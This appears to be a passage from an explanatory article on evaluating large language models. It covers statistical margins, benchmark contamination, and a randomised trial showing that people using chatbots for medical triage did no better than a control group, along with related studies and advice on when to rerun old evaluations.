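| Correlation within an article | Equivalent independent questions | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 719 | 2.9 points |
| 0.2 | About 370 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 127 | 7.0 points |

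The paper does not give the correlation, so the true margin is somewhere between 3 and 7 points. Many question sets have this problem, including reading tests with several questions about one passage.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because both models get the same easy and hard questions. This is why the 3.5-point gain between 2024 and 2025 was statistically significant even though each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. The reported test assumes that the hypotheses are independent. The gain would still be significant if results for hypotheses from the same article had a correlation of 0.2, but not if the correlation were close to 1.

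This kind of margin doesn't account for errors in the answer key or an unrepresentative choice of questions, so a test with 100,000 questions can have a tiny margin and still measure the wrong thing.

### Whether the model has seen the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but it had memorised the answers to 20 of them. It got 60 of the other 80 right, or 75%, which is the better estimate of how it would do on new questions.

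Researchers can contaminate a benchmark themselves by testing a model on it, because the company may train later models on those conversations. Balloccu and colleagues audited 255 studies and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. Exposure does not prove that a later model was trained on the questions, but it makes a high score on them harder to trust.

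Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and checking whether a model does worse on new questions of the same kind. They note that some models' scores dropped significantly on fresh problems similar to GSM8K, probably because of contamination. The drop varies between models, and GPT-4o lost only 0.3 points when Apple's researchers changed the names and numbers. A newly worded question can still be contaminated if the training data contain its source or a close variant.

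The business articles were freely available online, so some may have been in GPT-5 mini's training data. But memorised findings would have helped it reject unsupported hypotheses, and it rejected only 16.4% of them. Contamination therefore cannot have raised its score much.

Contamination generally casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. It is also a growing problem for old tests. A model from 2026 may have been trained on both the questions from a 2023 study and articles that explain the right answers.

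### Whether the test fits the use

Even a well-designed test with fresh questions may not predict what happens when people use a chatbot. The clearest evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at the University of Oxford. Andrew Bean also led the review of benchmarks.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten invented medical cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms, choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a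 search engine or went directly to a trusted website.

Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models, and then had GPT-4o simulate the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
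| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at identifying relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full description, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary details, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Many participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The participants' final lists were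 barely better, with 39% of the conditions relevant.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores did not predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the score was above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. The simulated patients were not a good substitute for people either. They did better on average, and the cases they found hard were mostly different from the ones people found hard.

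Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. They were also imagining symptoms for a small payment, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or ask more questions. Neither point explains why the control group did better at identifying conditions, since it had the same scoring and the same invented cases.

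The trial took place between August and October 2024, and its results were published in February 2026, when GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model. It also used the API, whose answers can differ from the app's. Bean, Payne and colleagues nevertheless write in the present tense on their project's website that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". In their paper they are more careful, and leave open whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the knowledge a model contains and what people get from it.

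In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. This result does not contradict the Oxford trial, because physicians know which details matter. But they also had trouble recognising bad advice. They resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, compared with 92% when they did not. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answers, so some of the difference may come from wrong answers that would have been convincing without a source.

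*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested a product that OpenAI offers to the public, but without human users. Researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and compared ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently to seek care against a standard set by doctors. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home.

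Such a test fits the product better than an exam does, but it still supplies the description that a patient would have to write. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that this omits an essential part of a consultation. In an older study it cites, doctors had already reached the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. A chatbot that answers correctly when given a complete description may still fail with an incomplete one if it doesn't ask for what is missing.

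### When to reuse an old result and when to rerun it

Repeating every study after every new release would be expensive and often pointless. Iacono suggests deciding whether to repeat a study claim by claim, based on how easily a new model could change the conclusion and how much depends on it. Nobody has yet tested his proposed categories, but they fit the cases above well. The table adapts them and adds a row for flaws in method.

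| Kind of finding | Example | Use for a current model |
|---|---|---|
| A score or ranking | GPT-5 mini's 80% on business hypotheses | Rerun the test |
| A claim that ChatGPT cannot do something | GPT-4's failure to multiply four-digit numbers | Rerun the test, with the tools that users have |
| The behavior of a product | How often ChatGPT refuses a question | Rerun after a change of model, settings or tools |
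| A pattern of errors | The bias towards "true" | Treat it as a likely weakness and check a small sample |
| How people use chatbots | Leaving out important symptoms | Reuse it, unless the product now handles this differently |
| A flaw in a method | Testing only prime numbers | Reuse it, since a new model does not repair the test |

An old success is usually better evidence about a current model than an old failure, because most later models have been stronger. But GPT-4's score on the prime-number test fell after an update in 2023, so before relying on an old success for something important, it is worth repeating at least the cases where an error would do the most harm.

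A failure found in an older model can suggest what to test in a current one. A tester could check for GPT-5 mini's bias by asking the current model about 50 new unsupported hypotheses, each from a different article. If it called 42 of them true (84%), the margin of error would be about 10 points, and the bias would clearly still be there. If it called only 20 of them true (40%), the bias would be much weaker. The test should also include supported hypotheses, because otherwise a model that always answered "false" would appear to have lost the bias.

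A rerun should use new questions of the same kind if the old ones are public. The earlier model should also answer the new questions if it is still available. Otherwise, the newer model could score higher only because the new questions are easier.
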